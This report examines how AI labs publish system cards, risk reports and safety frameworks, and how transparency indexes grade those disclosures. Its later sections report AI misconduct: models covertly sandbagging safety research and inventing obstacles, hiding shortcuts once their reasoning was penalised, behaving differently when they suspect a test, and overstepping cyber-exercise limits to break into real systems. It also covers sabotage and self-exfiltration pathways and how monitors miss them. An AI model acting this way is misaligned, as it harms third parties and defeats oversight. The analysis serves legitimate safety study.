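System cards have spread further than frameworks, probably because they are more useful to customers. A software company needs to know what a model can do and where it fails before building a product on it, so a lab would have to write much of a card anyway.

The safety sections need another explanation, which may be that labs had promised to publish safety reports. OpenAI set the example with GPT-4, and in July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made that promise in the White House commitments. xAI, which had only just started, made no such promise and didn't publish a model card with safety results for a flagship model until August 2025. This fits the explanation, though xAI differs from the other labs in many ways.

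By late 2025 all five companies were publishing cards, but the contents still differed. Among the documents that *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed, OpenAI's had the most extensive safety tests, while Meta's card for Llama 4 focused more on the model's environmental footprint and how to run a compressed version. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 focused on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attacks.

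Customer demand doesn't seem to explain these differences. If users chose models for their safety documentation, the most downloaded models should have more of it, but Chae and colleagues found that the safety language in open-weight models' cards depends mainly on who developed the model.

Scientific journals may have some influence too. DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, included little about safety. The company added more detail after *Nature* sent the paper to reviewers, and the journal published the longer version that September. Few labs face this pressure, because few submit the papers on their leading models to a journal.

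### Did the transparency index make labs disclose more?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the longest-running attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose. Companies scored an average of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025.

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that a public ranking can change what companies publish. After the first edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on the 100 items, and 14 did. On average, each released new information on about 17 items. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

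Much of the sharp fall in the average score in 2025 comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues dropped some items, made others stricter, and added new ones, including items on how companies acquire data and how people use their models. They also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. These four lowered the average, with DeepSeek scoring 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell much less, from about 55 to about 49.

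The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that submitted reports averaged 54. Some of that gap probably reflects how forthcoming the companies already were. But a company that writes its own report can also include previously unpublished facts, so the scores partly measure how much effort it put into the report.

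Even so, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The stricter items can't explain this, because the company stopped publishing facts it had published before. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, far more than most others. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025.

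IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest result in any edition of the index. It discloses six items that no other company does. The index gives rivals a clear example in IBM, but they haven't followed it so far.

IBM's customers may be part of the reason. It sells mainly to other businesses, as do AI21 Labs and Writer, the next two companies in the ranking. The four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine on transparency about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. A bank buying an AI system may worry about being sued over the data behind it. Unlike someone with a $20 subscription, it can ask the seller for details before signing a contract. Pressure from business buyers mostly produces the information they need, about data and costs, and much less about catastrophic risks.

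### Why the largest labs sit in the middle

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 transparency index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

In the economic model of disclosure, other labs would have to follow the most open one. Yet Anthropic discloses nearly every item that OpenAI does and several more, and OpenAI's score still fell by 14 points in 2025. Labs seem to compare themselves with close rivals and aim to be no worse.

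The similarities may also have causes other than imitation. Amazon discloses much the same items as Google, and Anthropic much the same as OpenAI. Amazon and Google both run large cloud businesses, so they may have similar legal concerns and customers. A ranking can't show whether one company is imitating another.

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the Summer 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares the two indexes, which measure different things, and adds each company's record on frameworks.

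| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Own safety framework by June 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | No | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 35 | C |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 32 | F |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | No | No | 26 | D- |
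| Mistral | Yes | No | 18 | F |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 14 | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not scored | D- |

Different kinds of openness don't spread together across labs. IBM publishes more about its model than anyone else but has no framework for severe risks. xAI has a framework but is tied for the lowest transparency score. DeepSeek scores slightly above Meta for transparency, partly because it is open about its methods, but far below Meta for safety.

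Mistral also casts doubt on the view that law alone will make lagging labs follow. It is based in France, where it is subject to the world's most extensive AI law, and it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice. Yet it had not published a framework and finished last in the safety index. However, European regulators couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, after the institute had collected its evidence.

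The institute's grades have their own weaknesses. The reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each item, and they must assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The broad order of the grades is more informative than a small difference between two companies.

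### Agents and silent updates

The norm is much weaker for AI agents, which can browse the web, write code or make purchases with little supervision. The AI Agent Index, a Cambridge-led project, examined 30 prominent agents from developers worth more than $1 billion each, using information available up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

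The researchers classed 13 of the 30 agents as highly autonomous, but developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these. They found no results from outside testing for 23 of the 30. Browser agents were among the most autonomous and had the least documentation, with 64 per cent of the safety information missing.

Nearly all the agents from outside China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have system cards. Agent developers can point to those cards and say the safety work has been done. But the cards describe the model before another company gives it a browser, a memory and permission to spend money. A web page with hidden instructions could hijack an agent even if the underlying model passed all its tests. Three large labs have published cards for agents, but so far few of the companies that build on their models have done the same.

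Disclosure is also weak after a model's release, when labs often make changes that can affect how it behaves. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose such changes. The average was 44 per cent of the available points, and scores ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. A customer may therefore have a full system card for a model that has since changed.

### Labs that published late or not at all

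If a norm has any force, a lab that breaks it should face consequences. In three cases from 2025, the consequences were small.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and said a card would come when the model was generally available, although the public could already use it. The first card appeared about three weeks later and was six pages long, while Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 that May had about 120. The delay mattered because Google reported that this model had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, and people had been using it for weeks before they could read that.

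The main consequence for Google was bad publicity. In August, 60 British members of parliament and peers signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. When it released Gemini 3 in November, it had a model card ready. The criticism may have helped, but Google had also signed the EU's code of practice in the meantime, which gave it a legal reason to publish more promptly. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still rated its cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

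OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Two days later the company released o3, a more capable model, with a full card, so it was still publishing cards but deciding for itself which models needed them. The White House commitments had set the threshold at the best models of mid-2023, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, so OpenAI's explanation holds only if the threshold rises with every release.

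A month later, OpenAI partly met critics' demands. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also opened a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page covered harmful content, attempts to get around safeguards, and factual errors, but not dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. OpenAI still held that a model behind the frontier needs no system card. If other labs adopted the same rule, each could release a series of very capable models and document only the best.

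xAI went furthest. At the French summit it had published only a draft of its safety framework, and it promised a revised version within three months. It took six. In the meantime, on 9 July 2025, it released Grok 4, which it described as the world's most capable model, without any system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, which is unusual because employees of competing labs rarely criticise each other's releases by name. Five days after the launch, xAI announced a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Google and Anthropic received similar contracts, so the department evidently did not treat a missing card as a reason to prefer xAI's rivals.

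On 20 August xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and its finished safety framework. Criticism from other labs may have led xAI to publish sooner, and so may European law, since three weeks earlier xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires such a framework.

xAI's improvement didn't last. In the 2026 safety index it fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not answer the survey. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no results on automated AI research. They also found no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed one of xAI's thresholds. xAI did, however, have a model card and a safety framework by then, unlike in July 2025.

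## Can a reader judge the risk from what labs publish?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the fullest safety documents from any lab. More than sixty of its 186 pages deal with misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic concludes that this risk is low, and an outsider can follow the whole argument but check only parts of it.

### How Anthropic gets to "low"

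The misalignment chapter covers the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation might, on its own initiative, tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular projects. It might plant flaws in code or corrupt training data to help later models. It might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine other AI developers or governments.

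Honest mistakes and sloppy work don't count. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that this exclusion is too broad, because most of the harm in the failures that led to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was incidental.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of what a model computes, whether or not anyone can observe it. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical or illegal, for example. A model that plots while giving a harmless answer would therefore be misaligned. The definition is sensible because a plotting model would have reason to look harmless, but it also means that nobody, including Anthropic, can measure misalignment directly.

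Anthropic then separates the misalignment it knows about from any it may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, showing up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk has three factors:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so it helps only if someone can estimate the factors. Anthropic mostly estimates them in words such as "unlikely" and "low". If one reader's estimate of each of the three factors is ten times higher than another's, the first reader's estimate of the risk will be 1,000 times higher.

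Eight claims support the overall rating:

| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't evade oversight well without leaving signs | Tests of whether models can reason or act covertly | Similar tests on released models, but not on unreleased ones |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Past misbehaviour, which Anthropic thinks came from trying to complete the task | Published accounts of incidents, but not most of the records behind them |
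| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, the training process, alignment tests | Published experiments, but not the training process |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar to claim 3, with less confidence | The same, though tests may miss the context that matters |
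| 5. Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably have to try many times, giving monitors many chances to catch it | The reasoning, but not the monitoring records |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Largely claim 1 | The reasoning |
| 7. The analysis of possible dangers is good enough | The eight pathways | All of it |
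| 8. The risk that someone engineers misalignment on purpose is low | The difficulty of doing so undetected, and a lack of people with a motive | The reasoning, but not the company's internal security |

Claim 7 is the easiest to check, because anyone can try to think of a ninth pathway. Mowshowitz rejects the claim, arguing that a lab's plans for eight pathways it has thought of are weak evidence of how it would handle one it hasn't. The eight would be better evidence if the lab had built its safeguards without considering those pathways and then tested the safeguards against them. He finds parts of claim 3 much harder to judge from outside, especially the arguments based on deliberately misaligned models and on the training process.

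### Would Anthropic have noticed?

The argument depends most on claim 1. Anthropic has seen few signs of severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would leave signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models were better at hiding than it thinks.

Claim 5 uses similar reasoning. Suppose monitors have a 10 per cent chance of catching each harmful attempt. If a model has to try 20 times, the monitors have an 88 per cent chance of catching it at least once. But this calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of being caught, regardless of the others. If the model acts only where it isn't monitored, more attempts don't increase the chance of detection.

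Something like this happened in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. Claude models treated the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and in several cases they broke into real organisations' systems. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that one incident from April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

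The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

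Mowshowitz takes the long delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. The case is an imperfect test of Anthropic's argument, because a real attack is harder to spot during an exercise in which the model is supposed to attack something, and because Claim 5 mainly concerns how staff use models for ordinary work. But the incidents show that keeping a very large number of records offers no protection until someone searches them for the right thing.

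Anthropic also published its rating before it had finished studying the evidence. On 4 August, ten days before the risk report came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had behaved badly in its tests. In September, Anthropic was still planning its own analysis of the test transcripts. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, confirms that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

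The August report lists four limitations. Models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. They may recognise tests more often than the company realises. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the chapter. According to Mowshowitz, it raised a concern he shares, that training may have taught models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer in general.

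### What the ratings mean

Anthropic reasoned that its eight claims supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The final rating therefore depended on Anthropic's judgement of how far to trust its own argument. That judgement was reasonable, but a reader can't reproduce it from the claims.

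Earlier ratings are also hard to compare. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low. In its April update, the company kept that rating but said the risk was higher than for previous models and that it needed to make faster progress on safeguards. The summary of the June system card for Mythos 5 first gave the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. The August rating of "low" covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, a category that replaced sabotage.

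The risk rose in April, but the label stayed the same. In August Anthropic changed the label, even though it thought its main argument still supported the old one. The June mistake was minor, and Anthropic corrected it openly. But without numbers, readers can't tell how much more risk "low" means than "very low", or what would lead Anthropic to choose "moderate".

### What reviewers could see

Anthropic tells readers when it has removed text from a public report. According to the April update, the removed text might help people misuse models, or it might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify publishing them. This general notice covers all the removals and doesn't identify which reason applies to which passage. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team got the full text.

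METR has reviewed three chapters of Anthropic's risk reports, on different terms each time. For the February chapter on automated research, it read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion.

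Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the August misalignment chapter a lighter review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Its feedback led only to small changes that didn't change the conclusions.

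METR had far more access for its review of the August chapter on automated research, including to extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

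Anthropic decided that its models had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than before. The company explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (reported in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

The published figures also support different conclusions about the risk. On one general index of capabilities, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a measure of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Readers could see from these figures that the decision was close, but they could learn only from METR that experts with much better access might have decided differently.

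Some failures don't appear in public documents until the lab discovers them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article from The Next Web, describes a gap in the filters' coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. Outsiders could not have learned from its published descriptions that the filters were not screening contractors' conversations.

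### The same points at OpenAI and Google

System cards usually give more test results and less argument about what the results mean. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares how labs report the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had substantially more relevant evidence than xAI's card for Grok 4.1, including evidence about monitoring. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model did notably better at combining its evidence into an overall assessment. None of the three addressed whether misalignment could spread while models are in use. Anthropic had discussed this in its risk report on Mythos, although Redwood thought Anthropic hadn't properly included the risk in the rest of its analysis.

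Newer documents from OpenAI and Google differ from Anthropic's in similar ways. The table uses OpenAI's announcement and system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, and Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October. It also includes earlier decisions by the two companies that show how they use thresholds.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
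| Test conditions | Alignment tests, together with evidence from the company's own use of its models | Simulated workplace tasks and other alignment tests, with results compared with the previous model's | Tests built to tempt the model to sabotage safety monitoring |
| Thresholds | A doubling in the pace of AI progress, among others; Anthropic judged in August that its models had not caused one | A critical level of hacking ability, which OpenAI could not rule out for Astra | An alert level below the main threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached for cyberattacks in 2025 |
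| Uncertainty | Four stated limitations and lower confidence than before | More signs that the model knew when OpenAI was testing it | No sabotage in the tests, but rare attempts in training to game the grading |
| From result to decision | Eight claims and an overall rating; the company has no plans to release Model 2 | A slower release for Astra | An early warning that a later version might need stronger safeguards |

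Readers can use OpenAI's comparison with the previous model to judge whether behaviour has improved. GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in the simulated workplace, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. The comparison doesn't show whether the previous model was safe enough. Google's finding of no sabotage seems more reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on whether the model had a convincing opportunity for sabotage in the tests.

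Neither approach lets a reader calculate the remaining risk. OpenAI's rule for Astra was at least easy to understand. The company couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, so it slowed the release. Anthropic gives readers a much longer argument, with more steps they can dispute.

Audits that count what a model card contains can't establish whether a reader can judge the risk from it. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found that many cards omit entire safety-critical categories, but even a card that includes every category may not explain why its results justify a release.

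### What safety frameworks let readers predict

A safety framework should help with this problem, because it sets out in advance what a lab will do with its results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tests how well twelve published frameworks do this. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which they based largely on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

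A framework that met their standard would begin with the largest risk the company is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. It would name a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a biology test, and a measurable requirement for the safeguards that a model with that score needs. It would also commit the company to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards fell short. An outsider could then predict the company's decision from a new test result.

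Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already identified. The companies tended to address dangers from loss of control by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

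Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies wrote commitments they could avoid. For example, a company might write that it "may consider" a pause, without specifying who would decide. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best current framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would score highest on governance, at 75 per cent, and lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, at 39 per cent. Governance may be easier because AI companies can copy practices from older industries. Even so, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role similar to a dedicated risk executive.

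The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Several labs have since revised their frameworks. But the low scores support the narrower conclusion that outsiders couldn't use these frameworks to predict what a company would do or to tell later whether it had kept its commitments.

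### When a model suspects a test

Even a precise framework depends on test results, which are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

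Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the tasks it believes are real, but in only 1 per cent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the testers will see it break the rule about 1.4 per cent of the time. Customers whose requests rarely arouse suspicion would see a rate close to 10 per cent. The testers could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave about 40 out of every 1,000, and even in those the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

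Nobody knows how differently real models behave when they suspect a test. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects one, its suspicion doesn't mislead anyone. Anthropic argued in August that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that it would do the most damage in the case that matters, a dangerous model, because such a model would have the strongest reason to behave well during a test. Awareness would distort the results much less for a safe model.

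A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause harm directly, as one incident in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests shows. According to the letter from Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Training a model to be less cautious when it suspects a test may therefore make it behave worse when it mistakes a real situation for a test.

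A system card can help by reporting how often a model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, under what conditions, and whether its behaviour changed when it did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that such suspicion increased in their latest models. These disclosures give readers a reason to trust the other results less, but readers can't tell from them how much less.

### Models that stay inside the lab

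System cards say little about models that only a lab's own staff use. The August risk report is an exception. It discloses that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. It also compares the model with Mythos 5 and describes, in general terms, how Anthropic reviews a model before internal use and monitors it afterwards.

There is no standard list of what labs should disclose about their internal use of models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes one. The list covers any model that a lab uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or running its core computing systems, even if the public can use it too. A publicly released model may have much wider permissions inside the lab, and its system card may not mention them.

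| Subject | What labs would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; their scores on a few benchmarks for AI research; any large jump in areas such as hacking; the share of internal computing they use |
| Use | The tasks they perform; whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews |
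| Safeguards | What protections are in place; how the lab has tried to defeat them; how the models perform on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access; which behaviour staff watch for and how they would respond; how often the lab reviews its rules |

Outsiders would learn more from some of these items than from another benchmark score. If models make most changes to a lab's training systems and humans review only a few of those changes, an error could spread into the next model before anyone notices. A lab that starts using a much larger share of its computing power for internal models may be automating its research faster than its public releases suggest.

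Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing this information might give away research plans or alarm competitors into automating their own research faster. Details of safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. They would therefore have labs publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. Labs would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

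Charnock and colleagues point out that labs already disclose similar facts when it suits them. Anthropic has said its staff became about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has said it used its coding model Codex to find errors in the training of later versions. Both statements also advertise the companies' products. Disclosing the share of changes that nobody reviewed would be much less flattering, and Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they learn.

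Outside access can also reveal problems that a list of disclosures wouldn't. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An accurate public description of those systems could still have led readers to overestimate their strength.

### When labs publish bad news about themselves

Labs sometimes disclose unflattering facts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google reported that during a training run it had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote down before answering. The model then openly discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

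A reader who saw only the first figure might have thought the model had become much more honest. Google gave the example to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what models write in their reasoning. The example is also relevant to Anthropic's claim 1, because people often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz notes, also discloses that training had exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading. Readers of that disclosure can get some idea from Google's figures of what such pressure can do.

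In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 per cent in the capabilities tasks, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no difference.

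OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks were things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought openly refusing such tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during training, but the company couldn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

OpenAI's finding that a model did worse safety work while monitors mostly failed to notice weakens a step in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic lists poor effort on safety research as one of its eight pathways, and argued in August that its safeguards would probably limit any catastrophic harm from it. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic would probably catch a model that deliberately held back, at least over time, but doubted that it would catch one that simply lacked motivation. However, OpenAI studied a different model with different monitors, and the drop it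 found, six percentage points, is far from a catastrophe.

Other people can use such findings in ways the lab didn't plan. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) discusses OpenAI's result alongside similar behaviour in Anthropic's and Z.ai's models, and argues that the models' motives often seem well-meaning. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the paper would have lacked the OpenAI case.

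Google and OpenAI each published figures that made their own model or methods look worse, and they deserve more trust for this than if they had published only good news. But readers can't know how many similar findings stay private, so they can't conclude from these two reports that labs usually disclose their mistakes.

### Writing for different readers

A customer, a government official and a safety researcher need different things from these documents. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often the model gives wrong answers about medical records, and a long discussion of sabotage won't help it choose. An official needs to know which danger thresholds a lab may be close to, how confident the lab is, and whether any outside expert disagrees. A researcher needs enough detail about the tests to repeat them.

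Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, recommends that before deciding what to document, organisations consider what each group of readers cares about, what motivates them and what gets in their way. The intended readers should take part in this exercise if possible, but it is useful even when secrecy prevents them from doing so.

Labs have begun to offer simpler versions of their disclosures. Anthropic's Transparency Hub collects information about its models' development, safety tests and enforcement of its rules. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the hub as a way to help users understand how companies build and test AI. A clear web page can save customers from reading a system card, but it doesn't make the claims easier to check.

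Officials have the most to gain from a short document that includes disagreements. A summary of Anthropic's August risk report would need to say that the company didn't think its models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, and that METR thought they plausibly had. METR published its view on its own website on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report.

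## Do labs keep the commitments they publish?

To check whether a lab kept a commitment, readers first need to know which version applied at the time. Labs often revise their safety frameworks, and a new version may weaken or drop earlier commitments. Most labs publish some account of their changes, such as a changelog or a blog post, but readers who rely on it will miss many of them.

### Changes that labs don't mention

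In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much companies change their commitments. Zhu collected nearly every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement by a company that it will or may do something. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose or what has to follow from a test result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force doesn't count.

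For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. The account might identify the change and its direction. It might only allude to it, for example by mentioning that safeguard requirements had changed. Or it might leave the change out. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (changes left out + changes alluded to) ÷ all material changes

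lenient rate = changes left out ÷ all material changes

Suppose a lab makes ten material changes, and its changelog identifies four, alludes to three and leaves out three. The strict omission rate is 60 per cent, because it counts the three changes alluded to as omissions. The lenient rate counts only the three left out, so it is 30 per cent.

Companies published an account of the revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 per cent) were silent on the strict definition and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient one. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so it has no rate of silent changes.

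| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Share of altered commitments that were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
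| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | Changelog | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict definition, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

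Google DeepMind defined one of its thresholds for automated research as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework dropped both the figure and the dates, though the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to new models for testing. In version 2 of its framework, it left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this. Meta was more candid about a bigger change, stating in its changelog that the rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

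Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. People who write changelogs may think in broad themes and lose track of individual commitments. That would explain why so many changes are left out, but not why weakened commitments are left out more often. Companies may prefer to describe what they have added.

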